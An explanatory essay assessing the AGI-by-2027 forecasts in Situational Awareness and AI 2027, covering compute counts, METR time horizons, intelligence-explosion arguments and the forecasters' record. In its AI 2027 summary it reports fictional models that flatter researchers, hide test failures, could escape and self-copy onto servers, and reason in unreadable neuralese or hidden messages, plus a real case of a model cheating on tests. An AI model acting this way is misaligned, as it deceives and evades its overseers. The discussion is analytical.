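# Scenario forecasts of AGI by 2027: Situational Awareness, AI 2027 and their record so far

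## What these forecasts are and the terms they use

A scenario forecast is a prediction in the form of a story. The forecaster describes one possible future in dated steps, with numbers that readers can check once the dates have passed. An ordinary forecast gives a probability for a single question, such as whether a given event will happen before 2028. A scenario writer answers hundreds of such questions together and has to keep the answers consistent.

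Two scenario forecasts placed artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2027. AGI means AI that can do the cognitive work of a skilled human across most fields, though each forecaster defines it a little differently. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June of that year after working at OpenAI. He based his forecast on trends in computing power and algorithms, and his threshold for AGI in 2027 was a model that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He expected superintelligence, AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, by the end of the decade.

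*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, is a story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AIs speed up its AI research until it has superintelligence in December 2027. The story has two endings, one disastrous and one hopeful. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Eli Lifland ranked first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard, Thomas Larsen had done AI safety research, and Romeo Dean, then finishing his degrees at Harvard, handled the computing-power estimates. All four worked for a new nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them readable.

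### The units of measurement

An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten, so two OOMs are a factor of one hundred. Half an OOM is a factor of about 3.2, not five. Kokotajlo and his co-authors estimate that OpenAI used 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3 and 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4, which is about 67 times as many, or 1.8 OOMs more. Forecasters like the unit because they can add OOMs instead of multiplying factors.

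Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Suppose a company trains its next model with ten times the computation and a method that gets the same result from a third as much. The new model has thirty times the effective compute of the old one, or roughly 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs), one from the added computation and half from the method. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his series, Aschenbrenner adds a third kind of gain, "unhobbling". A model may have abilities that its users cannot access, and tools, room to reason in steps, or software that lets it act on its own can bring them out. His case for AGI by 2027 adds up all three kinds of gain.

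Much of *AI 2027* relies on a measure called the time horizon, which the research organisation METR devised. It expresses what an AI can do in terms of human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine learning. The shortest take a person seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. A mid-length task, finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, takes nine minutes. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

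METR then had skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, do the tasks against the clock, and took the typical time of the successful attempts as each task's length. For 21 tasks it had no human runs and used researchers' estimates. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and METR scored every try as a pass or a fail. Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, so for each model the researchers fitted a smooth falling curve:

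chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the task's length in human time, and h and β are the two fitted parameters. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The exponent β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.86 has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, about 80% for a twelve-minute task and about 20% for a five-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore about twelve minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR found a gap of about that size in real models.

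A one-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human about an hour. It does not mean that the AI works for an hour, or that it can do whatever a person does in an hour. The time a task takes also depends on the person. When METR tried the method on its own code repositories, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AIs' results fitted the contractors' times better. The models also did worse on "messier" tasks, those without clear feedback or where the worker has to look for information. For these reasons, and because a sample with unusually easy tasks raises every model's horizon at once, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's value. Their paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and how far that trend can be extended became the main technical dispute over *AI 2027*.

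Kokotajlo's team uses a "progress multiplier" to describe how much AI speeds up AI research. It is how many times faster algorithms improve with AI help than they would with humans alone. If a company makes as much progress in one week with its AIs as it would have made in a week and a half without them, its multiplier is 1.5. The multiplier accounts for time spent waiting for experiments to run, so an AI that writes code ten times faster than a person may produce a multiplier far below ten. It excludes growth in computing power, which the team estimates drives about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 1.5 speeds up overall progress by only about a quarter.

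The multiplier is a relative speed. With a multiplier of 100, researchers would reach in weeks whatever they would otherwise have reached in five or ten years. If good ideas would have run out after those years of work, they would run out after those weeks too.

### Dates, and the price of detail

Much of the confusion about *AI 2027* comes from its title, which can be read as a median or a modal year. A forecaster's median year is the year by which they give the event a 50% chance of having happened, and their modal year is the single most likely year. For example, a forecaster might give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, and spread the other 48% over later years and never. Their mode is 2027, but their median is 2029, when the running total first passes 50%. The mode often falls years before the median because probability can stretch far into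 the future but not into the past.

The *AI 2027* team added a note to its site in November 2025 explaining that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Alexander had already written on launch day, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, that Kokotajlo's median had slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing and that other members of the team had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. They kept the date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and, Alexander added, "because it would be annoying to change". He suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", with perhaps a one-in-five chance of things going that fast or faster.

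That concerns only the date. The whole story is far less likely, as with any detailed story, because every step has to happen. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all five happen is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. For twenty steps at 90% each, it is about 12%. *AI 2027* has many more than twenty steps, some of them unlikely on their own. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 interview with Daniel Filan, Lifland gave perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs end up with.

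It is more useful to ask which steps a scenario's conclusion depends on than whether every detail will come true, since its authors concede that some won't. In *AI 2027*, Chinese spies steal the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI. Without the theft, the politics of the story would change, but the forecast of when AIs can do a programmer's job would hardly move. If AIs turned out to be of little help to AI research, however, the scenario would no longer lead to superintelligence in December 2027.

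Lifland pointed out to Filan that a writer who always chooses the most likely next event will produce an unrealistic story. If each month has a 3% chance of something extraordinary, the most likely outcome for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so the writer would never include an extraordinary event. Yet the chance of at least one over two years is about 52%. A realistic story has to include some unlikely events, and the writer will probably pick the wrong ones.

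Kokotajlo told Clara Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few targeted claims, but that writing it out shows the writer which possibilities fit together and which have plot holes. His team, for example, tried for some time to write a good ending in which humanity slows down long enough to be safe even if the technical problem proves hard, but could not find international politics that made it believable. A concrete story also lets opponents say exactly where they disagree, and lets everyone check later who was right.

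Lifland gave another reason, that people will read a scenario to the end and find it more real than an abstract argument. This is true, but the details that make a story vivid also make it less likely, and readers who find each step plausible will tend to believe the whole story more than they should.

### The forecast of 2021

Kokotajlo had done this once before. On 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo (2021), in *What 2026 looks like*, a post on the forum LessWrong, told the story of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. He wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 on top of it, and so on. Several of his guesses were remarkable for their time:

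- For 2023 he had companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars to train their largest models and earning it back within a year or so. By the end of that year, Collier notes, OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $2 billion.
- For 2025 he wrote that making models bigger was no longer the fashion, and that developers were instead making them run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating AI calls. That is a fair description of reasoning models and agent software.
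- For 2026 he had AI assistants at last doing serious paid work, and hundreds of millions of people talking regularly to chatbots. Kokotajlo now thinks the number of users was too low.

Kokotajlo also got things wrong. He predicted a "full-on chip battle" between the United States and China, with export controls, in 2024, but the US government restricted chip exports in late 2022. He expected AI to match human experts at the negotiation board game Diplomacy in 2025. Meta's Cicero played at a strong human level in 2022, though against people who did not know they faced a machine. More importantly, he thought that training on games would turn chatbots into agents, whereas the companies used exercises in mathematics, coding and web research.

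*What 2026 looks like* was most wrong about propaganda. It predicted that AI-powered persuasion and censorship would grow until the internet split into separate ideological territories, each with its own software. Nothing like that has happened. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this", but insisted that nobody outside the companies and the bot farms can measure the effect well. He also predicted that new chip factories would ease the chip shortage in 2024, but it got worse.

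The errors in Kokotajlo's 2021 post follow a pattern. The technical and government milestones he misdated came sooner than he had written, while his overly bold predictions were usually about society or construction. When Collier suggested to him that bullish forecasters underestimate how long physical things take, he disagreed, saying that factories were only one case and that he had correctly predicted there would be no self-driving boom. He has a point that the sample is small, but the later chapters of *AI 2027* depend heavily on governments and factories, the areas where the 2021 post gives the least reason for confidence.

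In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), a LessWrong user picked out 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or ambiguous and 7 wrong. The share judged fully right fell from seven in nine for 2022 to seven in sixteen for 2024, and the technical predictions did better than the social ones. The grader spent about an hour on this, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Lifland, who published *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo a little over five weeks later. The scores are some evidence of how accurate the predictions were, but they are not an independent audit.

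The post gave Kokotajlo credibility. OpenAI hired him about a year later. After he left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, his team presented the 2021 post's record as a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously, and many readers agreed. Collier found parts of the new scenario implausible but said that rereading the older post made her nervous. Asked how much it should increase her trust in him, Kokotajlo said, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either."

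That discount seems about right, and if anything it should be steep. People remember Kokotajlo's 2021 post because it did well, and nobody has counted the detailed forecasts from that year that did badly. The post was also easier to get right because it followed a technology that improved fairly steadily, from predicting text to chatting to acting as an agent. *AI 2027* also follows existing trends for its first two years, and calls that part "substantially more grounded than what follows", because from 2027 the AIs in the story speed up their own development and past trends are no longer a guide. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page says that its tabletop exercise, a role-played version of the story, begins in April 2027 because that is the last moment that feels "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

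The 2021 post stopped just before 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was then about 2029, and he had a draft chapter for 2027 in which AIs take over. He found it difficult and confusing to write and never finished it, but *AI 2027* in effect takes its place.

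## June 2024: AGI by 2027 from counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, until OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for what it considered a leak of sensitive information. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he attributed the dismissal to having asked outside experts to comment on a safety document. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness* while launching an investment firm focused on AGI. He wrote on the essays' website that the firm's main backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe.

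Critics pointed out early on that he had a stake in the conclusion. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024), a critique for the site Lawfare, gave this as one reason to examine the argument closely. *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained* (Buchwald, 2026) reported that the fund, also called Situational Awareness, then grew from hundreds of millions of dollars to tens of billions in about two years. In July 2026, losses on shares it had bought with borrowed money forced it to sell most of its public holdings. The fund's results don't test the forecast, whose premises have to be checked one by one, because AI share prices can rise or fall whether or not AI can do a researcher's job by 2027.

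### The count

Aschenbrenner starts by comparing GPT models to children of different ages. He compares GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to a preschooler because it could string a few plausible sentences together but could barely count to five. GPT-3 (2020) could correct grammar and do very basic arithmetic, like a child in elementary school. GPT-4 (2023) wrote fairly sophisticated code and beat most high-school students on their own exams, so he calls it a smart high-schooler. He then measures, in orders of magnitude, how much developers put into the models over those four years, and estimates whether they will put in as much again by the end of 2027.

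The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-2 with about 4 × 10^21 operations and GPT-4 with between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25. Aschenbrenner puts the increase at 3,000 to 10,000 times, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. That is about twice as fast as the longer trend of half an OOM a year, because between GPT-2 and GPT-3 OpenAI went from a small experiment to filling a whole data centre, which a company can do only once. He expects a smaller increase next. He considers two more OOMs "very likely" by the end of 2027, on a cluster costing tens of billions of dollars, and three plausible, on one costing $100 billion or more.

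For algorithms, he relies on studies of how much computation a model needs to reach a fixed score. On ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, that amount fell by about half an order of magnitude a year from 2012 to 2021. Epoch AI found a similar rate for language models, but with wider error bars because the leading companies no longer publish their methods. He cross-checks this against prices. GPT-4 cost about as much to use at launch as GPT-3 had, despite being far better. He also estimates that the cost of getting half the problems right on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, fell by nearly three orders of magnitude in under two years. In a footnote, he multiplies factors of 20 and 30 to get 600, and he concedes that this is the cost of running a model, which can fall faster than the cost of training one.

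| Gain, in OOMs | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5–4 | 2–3 |
| Better algorithms | 1–2 | 1–3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute (the sum) | 4.5–6 | 3–6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (no number) | from raw text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

The best guess in *Situational Awareness*, "another ~100,000x" (five OOMs) in four years, is ten times what its stated rates yield. Half an OOM a year from computation and half from algorithms add up to four OOMs in four years, which is less than the smallest estimate for the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Reaching five requires either building the $100 billion cluster, which the essay called only plausible, or counting from 2022, when OpenAI says it finished GPT-4's main training run. Counting from 2022 is fair, since 2022 to the end of 2027 is five years.

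If the best guess is right, a company that needed three months (roughly 130,000 minutes) to train GPT-4 could train an equally good model 100,000 times faster, in about a minute. Aschenbrenner infers that if five OOMs took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler, five more should produce something like an expert with a doctorate, and unhobbling should turn that expert from a chatbot into a colleague who can work independently for weeks.

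### What the count assumes

Aschenbrenner remarks that AI has been progressing at roughly three times the pace of child development, and he forecasts from the school ladder by extending that pace. A child takes about thirteen years to get from preschool to the end of high school, and another thirteen would make the graduate a thirty-year-old scientist. But age is a poor measure of ability. The forecast assumes that a high-schooler is about as far from a research scientist as a preschooler is from a high-schooler, which nobody has shown.

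Kannegieter disputes a lower rung of the ladder, the comparison of GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler. A competent teenager can drive, do accurate arithmetic with long numbers and be trusted not to invent court cases for a legal brief, and GPT-4 could do none of these. On the other hand, few teenagers can write a grocery list in iambic pentameter. Aschenbrenner had conceded that the comparison was "difficult and flawed", and put most of GPT-4's failures down to hobbling. He thought the raw intelligence was mostly there, but developers had yet to bring it out. This makes the ladder almost impossible to test, because successes count as evidence of intelligence while failures can be put down to hobbling. His estimate of how long GPT-4 could reason is more informative. He thought it could make coherent use of a few hundred tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) when reasoning, which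 he equated to a few minutes of human thought. Even a smart high-schooler with that limit would be of little use to an employer.

Aschenbrenner's next premise, that each OOM brings an equal gain, has better support. Researchers have found that language models get better at predicting text at a steady rate with each OOM of effective compute, and he reckons that the pattern has held for more than 15 OOMs. He adds that scores on practical tests follow the same pattern once someone finds the right log-log graph, as OpenAI's results on coding problems did over six OOMs. That is weaker evidence, because a researcher who can choose the graph afterwards will often find a straight line. Even a genuine straight line wouldn't show how high the pass rate must climb before a company can do without its engineers.

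The record of people who bet on slower progress supports Aschenbrenner's argument more. When researchers released MATH in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of its problems. By the middle of 2022 they solved 50%, above even the upper range that professional forecasters had given the previous August. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet that no AI would get an A on his midterm exam by 2029, and GPT-4 got one two months later. These cases show that sceptics had underestimated the pace, but they are all exams, and they are the cases that someone who already expected fast progress would choose.

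Kannegieter thought that scale would not fix some failures. Models that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. GPT-4 never got above 10% on the arithmetic problems he cites once the numbers reached five digits. On the first version of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of visual puzzles that a model can't solve by recalling text, the best score in July 2024 was 43%, against a human average of 84%. He concluded that language models can't reason. Later models, beginning with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024, scored far above 43% on that version of ARC. His more modest claim, that scale would not lead to AGI without further innovation, did not really contradict Aschenbrenner, who was also counting on new methods.

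### Data and unhobbling

Aschenbrenner wrote that his forecast might fail because training data is limited, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out." Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, while one large public copy of the web holds about 30 trillion after duplicates are removed. Training on the same text repeatedly helps at first, but the gains vanish after about 16 passes.

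He still guessed that the companies would solve it. He compared current training to skimming a mathematics textbook once at great speed, whereas a student reads a few pages, discusses them, tries the exercises and tries again after failing. He argued that models that learned like the student could get much more from the same text. His precedent was AlphaGo, the Go program that first imitated human games and then became superhuman by playing millions of games against itself.

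Kannegieter replies that Go has a clear winner, so AlphaGo always had a signal of whether it had done well, while most real work provides no such signal. He points out that the AlphaGo talk Aschenbrenner cites makes the same point within minutes. He adds that much expert knowledge has never been written down, and that model-generated text is contaminating the web from which later models learn. He sees Aschenbrenner's optimism as only faith that researchers will find a solution. That description is fair, though by 2024 such faith had often proved justified in deep learning.

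The worry about the quantity of data looks smaller than either of them suggests. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030* estimated that text, images, audio and video together would offer the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030, enough for training runs of between 6 × 10^28 and 2 × 10^32 operations. Aschenbrenner's most ambitious figure for computation, three OOMs above GPT-4, is at most 4 × 10^28, which is below even the low end of that range, though his date is more than two years earlier. The lack of a particular kind of data is a bigger problem. As he says in a footnote, the internet contains hardly any complete records of how a person thought through a month-long project, and an AI researcher's job consists of such projects.

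Unhobbling is supposed to fill that gap, but it is the only term in the sum without a number. Aschenbrenner offers partial estimates of its worth in model size or compute. People rated a small model trained on human feedback as highly as a model more than 100 times larger without that training. On mathematics, having a model reason in steps was worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute. An Epoch AI survey of techniques such as tools and agent software found gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more effective compute on many benchmarks. METR measured the effect more directly on its agent tasks, where the same underlying GPT-4 went from 5% to nearly 40% with better training and tools on top.

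The gains from unhobbling are real, but they can't be converted into OOMs at a single rate, because the rate depends on the task. Reasoning in steps greatly improves a model's mathematics but probably does little for its memory of dates. The conversion is loose even for the largest gain Aschenbrenner projects, which comes from letting models think for months' worth of tokens instead of minutes' worth. In a 2021 experiment with the board game Hex, 1.2 OOMs more thinking time could replace about one OOM of training. At that rate, four OOMs more thinking would be worth about three of training, or very roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But Hex has fixed rules and a definite result, and Aschenbrenner introduces the rate with an "if".

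Aschenbrenner says unhobbling is hard to measure on the same scale as the other factors, and he leaves it out of his total. But his threshold for AGI depends on it more than on anything he does count. Without it, he writes, the world could be "stuck with merely expert chatbots". The trends on his graph therefore support a forecast of a very clever chatbot, and the further step to AGI depends on his judgement about what engineers will manage to fix.

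Reliability was one of the things they had to fix. Kannegieter complains that the word "hallucination", for the false statements that models make up, appears once in 165 pages. An agent that builds on its own work needs a very low error rate. If each step is right 99% of the time and nobody catches the mistakes, a hundred steps will all be right only 37% of the time. Aschenbrenner's nearest answer is that "a small amount" of reinforcement learning, training by trial and reward, might teach models to notice and correct their errors. He did not estimate how much more reliable they had to become.

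### Why this decade

Aschenbrenner used to think it unreasonable to put so much probability on AGI arriving in one particular decade. He explains in an addendum that he changed his mind because forecasters should spread their uncertainty over OOMs of effective compute, which grows faster in some decades than in others. At its fastest, Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, added 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade. He expects more than ten in the 2020s.

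Most of that comes from gains that developers can make only once. Companies went from spending a million dollars on a model to planning clusters that cost billions. By 2030 he expects clusters of $100 billion or even $1 trillion, about as much as the economy can support. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the economy, and at 2% a year a tenfold increase takes about 116 years. Chip designers will also have finished tailoring their chips to AI, and most of the talented people who could work on algorithms will already be doing so. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* supports the point about spending. It finds that the hardware cost of the leading machines has doubled every year, and that on this trend the largest in 2030 would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and draw nine gigawatts of power. Four more doublings would raise the cost of a single machine to trillions of dollars.

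A forecaster might think AGI needs between 0 and 16 more OOMs than GPT-4 had, with every amount equally likely. If developers add eight OOMs by the end of 2030, this forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by then. If the pace then drops to two OOMs a decade, each later decade adds only 12.5 percentage points. Half the probability therefore falls before the end of 2030, even though the forecaster considers every amount in the range equally likely.

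The argument is good, but it supports a weaker claim than "AGI by 2027". It makes some year in this decade the most likely one, and Aschenbrenner himself says that people can reasonably disagree about the median. It also implies that if the 2020s end without AGI, the wait could be very long. And it assumes that enough OOMs will produce AGI. If AGI needs a new idea, more spending might bring that idea sooner, but no one can say how much sooner. Surveyed AI researchers expected much slower progress. Kannegieter cites their estimate of a 50% chance of automating work like AI research by 2060, and notes that others suspect the survey leans towards short timelines.

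### From AGI to superintelligence in a year

Aschenbrenner's forecast continues past AGI to superintelligence. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a section of Situational Awareness, he takes up an idea that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". He argues that AI would only have to automate AI research for this, rather than the whole economy, and that people do AI research entirely on computers.

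He first estimates how many automated researchers a company could run. He assumes it will have the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia A100 chips by 2027, each costing about $1 an hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price, a dollar bought about 33,000 tokens, so thirty million chips would produce about a trillion tokens an hour. He guesses that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so this output would match about 170 million people. He rounds that up to 200 million and sets half the chips aside for experiments, which leaves 100 million researchers working day and night. The company could also run fewer, faster copies, since in theory one copy running 25 times faster can replace 125 slower ones. It would then have about a million researchers, each thinking at around 100 times human speed.

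The figure assumes that much smarter models will cost no more per token than GPT-4 Turbo did, and that a token of AI reasoning is equivalent to a token of human thought. Aschenbrenner says the exact number hardly matters. He has a point, because he assumes a small speedup relative to the added research effort. A few hundred human researchers at a leading company sustain half an OOM of algorithmic progress a year, and he claims that roughly a million times more effort would speed that up tenfold. That would fit a decade's progress, five OOMs, into one year.

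Aschenbrenner lists possible obstacles. One is the part of a researcher's job that AI can't yet do. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% would still limit the overall speed-up to ten times, and at 70% the limit would be just over three times. He accepts this and offers a slower schedule, with work going 1.5 to 2 times faster in 2026 or 2027, three times faster a year later, and ten times faster by 2028 or 2029. Another obstacle is that algorithmic improvement may reach a limit. There must be one, since 25 OOMs of improvement would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten operations, but he sees no reason to expect it within the next five OOMs, given how much less data a human brain needs than an AI model.

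This list leaves out the supply of data, although he had treated it as a serious risk on the way to AGI. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* argues that a shortage of data could also hold back AIs that improve their successors.

Aschenbrenner regards computation for experiments as the most important bottleneck. A hundred million researchers would have to share the same chips, and many might spend their time waiting for results. He argues that they would use the chips at least ten times more effectively. They could test ideas on small models, as researchers did with eight chips over a few days when they invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They could also check every line of code before a run. Colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and choosing experiments well would cut the computation needed for most projects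 by a factor of 3 to 10.

The sharpest version of the objection came from his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the best models, which suggests that the scarce resource is chips. Aschenbrenner replies that few of these academics are good enough, that most worked on other subjects, and that outsiders don't know what the companies know. He adds that Google DeepMind was rumoured to have far more chips for experiments than OpenAI but did not pull ahead. His reply weakens the comparison with academics, but a rumour about one company is weak evidence that chips are not the scarce resource.

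The computation problem also affects his answer to the worry that ideas get harder to find. He says the outcome depends on whether each tenfold gain makes the next more or less than ten times harder. Over four years, algorithms became about 100 times more efficient, while the number of good researchers at a leading company grew perhaps tenfold. So algorithms 100 times more efficient would allow 100 times more automated research, and since the next round needs only ten times more, progress would sustain itself.

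That calculation includes people but not chips, although he describes research effort and computation as complementary. Suppose both matter equally, so that total input is the square root of their product, and computation for experiments grew 100-fold over the same four years, in line with his trend for training. Then input grew about 32-fold (the square root of 10 × 100) for 100 times more progress. In the explosion, 100 times better algorithms would multiply the researchers by 100 but leave the chips unchanged, so input would grow only tenfold. That is less than the 32-fold needed for another round, so the explosion would die down. Better algorithms also let experiments run on less computation, as Aschenbrenner points out, but they did so in the past four years too, and including this effect in both periods doesn't change the result.

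His fallback argument is stronger. Even without a chain reaction, he argues, the one-time increase in researchers would be large enough to bring many OOMs before its effect faded. On the same assumptions, a million times more researchers would raise the input a thousandfold, which is worth about four OOMs, though these might take longer than a year to arrive. This works only if extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists the possibility that, beyond some point, no amount of thinking will speed up research without more chips as one of the strongest objections to an explosion driven by software alone.

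## April 2025: the AI 2027 story and its two endings

The AI Futures Project described an intelligence explosion in a month-by-month story, rather than in a calculation like Aschenbrenner's. In the story, an American company, the White House and a Chinese rival react to each new AI model.

### How the team wrote it

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Dean and Alexander wrote AI 2027, but they contributed unequally. Lifland told Filan in episode 50 of AXRP that he wrote a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the plot, and he, Lifland and Larsen all worked on every part of the story. Dean worked part-time, forecasting computing power and security. Alexander worked far fewer hours than the others, but Lifland thinks his rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the story's success.

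They wrote one period at a time, as Kokotajlo had done in 2021, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over, many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and technical AI work. The exercises could show how officials and executives might react to a sudden jump in AI ability, but they give little evidence about whether the jump will happen, because the players take it as given.

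The team also published numerical models alongside the story. Lifland said that the computing-power forecast came early and went more or less straight into the text. The models for when AI automates coding, and for how fast AI progresses afterwards, came later, when moving the story to 2028 or making its takeoff twice as slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. These later models influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the team mainly used them to explain reasoning already in the plot, so they are not independent evidence for it.

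The team wrote the disastrous ending first and says it was not aiming for any particular result. For the hopeful ending, it deliberately looked for a good outcome from the same starting point, and Kokotajlo and Lifland write in their notes that this was harder. Lifland told Filan that they wanted to know what success would look like, and that they worried a single ending would make them seem more certain than they were.

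### 2025 and 2026: Agent-1

The story opens in mid-2025, when companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but the agents bungle tasks and few people adopt them. Specialised coding agents do better. They take instructions over workplace chat, make substantial changes to code on their own and sometimes save days of work, though the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month.

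By late 2025, OpenBrain is building the largest data centres in the world, and its American competitors are three to nine months behind. Its best public model, Agent-0, took 10^27 operations to train, and the new data centres can handle a run of 10^28. AI 2027 describes this as a thousand times more than GPT-4, but by its own figure for GPT-4 it is 500 times more. The error hardly affects the plot, which depends more on how OpenBrain uses its chips. The company focuses on AIs that are good at AI research, because each part of the research it automates helps it build the next model sooner.

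Agent-1 is the first product of this strategy. In early 2026 it gives OpenBrain a progress multiplier of 1.5. The model knows more facts than any human and solves well-specified coding problems extremely quickly, but is bad at simple tasks with many steps, such as beating a video game it hasn't played before. *AI 2027* compares it to "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management."

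Both endings depend on whether OpenBrain's models are aligned, meaning that they have the goals their developers intend. Doubts about this first arise with Agent-1. OpenBrain writes the intended goals and rules into a document, the "Spec", and trains Agent-1 until it has memorised the rules and can reason about them. But the engineers can only watch how the model behaves. They can't look inside it to check whether it has adopted the rules or only learned to appear to follow them. Agent-1 often tells researchers what they want to hear, and in a few staged tests it hides evidence that it failed.

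In mid-2026, China's leader commits to a national AI effort, which gathers the country's best researchers around one company, DeepCent. Late in the year, OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1. The stock market has risen 30% over the year, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and an anti-AI protest in Washington draws 10,000 people.

The authors say they are much less certain about events from 2027 on. In the story, AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at every task in about a year. The team calls this roughly its median guess for how long that step takes, but thinks it could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

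### 2027: Agent-2 to Agent-4

| Model and date in the story | Copies at work | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1, early 2026 | no figure | 1.5 |
| Agent-2, January 2027 | thousands | 3 |
| Agent-3, March 2027 | 200,000, at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| Agent-3, June 2027 | 250,000 | 10 |
| Agent-4, September 2027 | 300,000, at about 50 times human speed | about 50 |

OpenBrain never stops training Agent-2, whereas developers usually finish training a model before they release it. Every day OpenBrain updates the model on data that the previous day's version generated, and it keeps adding new exercises in coding, research and video games. It also pays people billions of dollars to record themselves working through long tasks, a kind of data that Aschenbrenner had noted was missing from the internet. Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments,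 but its research taste, or skill at choosing which experiments to run, only matches that of an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile.

OpenBrain's safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped and tried to survive, it might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. The company keeps the model secret. Apart from spies, only about 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 government officials know what it can do. In February, China steals the model's weights.

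In March, thousands of copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make two breakthroughs, which lead to Agent-3. One breakthrough is "neuralese". A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and if it needs more steps of reasoning than it has layers, it has to write something down and read it back. Each token it writes is one of roughly 100,000 options, so it carries about 17 bits of information, about as much as a single number. With neuralese, the model instead passes its internal state, a list of several thousand numbers, back to its early layers. This can carry over 1,000 times more information, but people can't read it as they can read English.

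When the team published AI 2027, it knew of no leading company that used neuralese in its best models, although researchers at Meta had tried it in 2024. Neuralese makes training less efficient. When a model learns from existing text, it can predict every word of a sentence at once, because the words are already there. With neuralese it has to predict one word at a time. The team guesses that better techniques will make neuralese worthwhile by April 2027. If not, they suggest, models might reason in an artificial language or learn to hide messages in harmless-looking English.

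Much of the plot of AI 2027 depends on the first AIs to automate research no longer reasoning in mostly honest English. The team concedes that if these AIs still do, people will find misalignment much more easily and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". OpenAI, for example, caught one of its models cheating on its tests in training partly because the model had written "let's hack" in its reasoning.

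The other breakthrough is a better form of "iterated distillation and amplification". OpenBrain amplifies a model by spending far more computation than usual on each problem, letting the model think for longer or running many copies, and keeping only the best answers. It then distils the result by training a new model to produce answers of that quality quickly and with less computation, and repeats the process with the new model. For example, if a model solves a problem once in twenty attempts, it can make a hundred attempts, and a checking program will probably find about five good solutions to train on.

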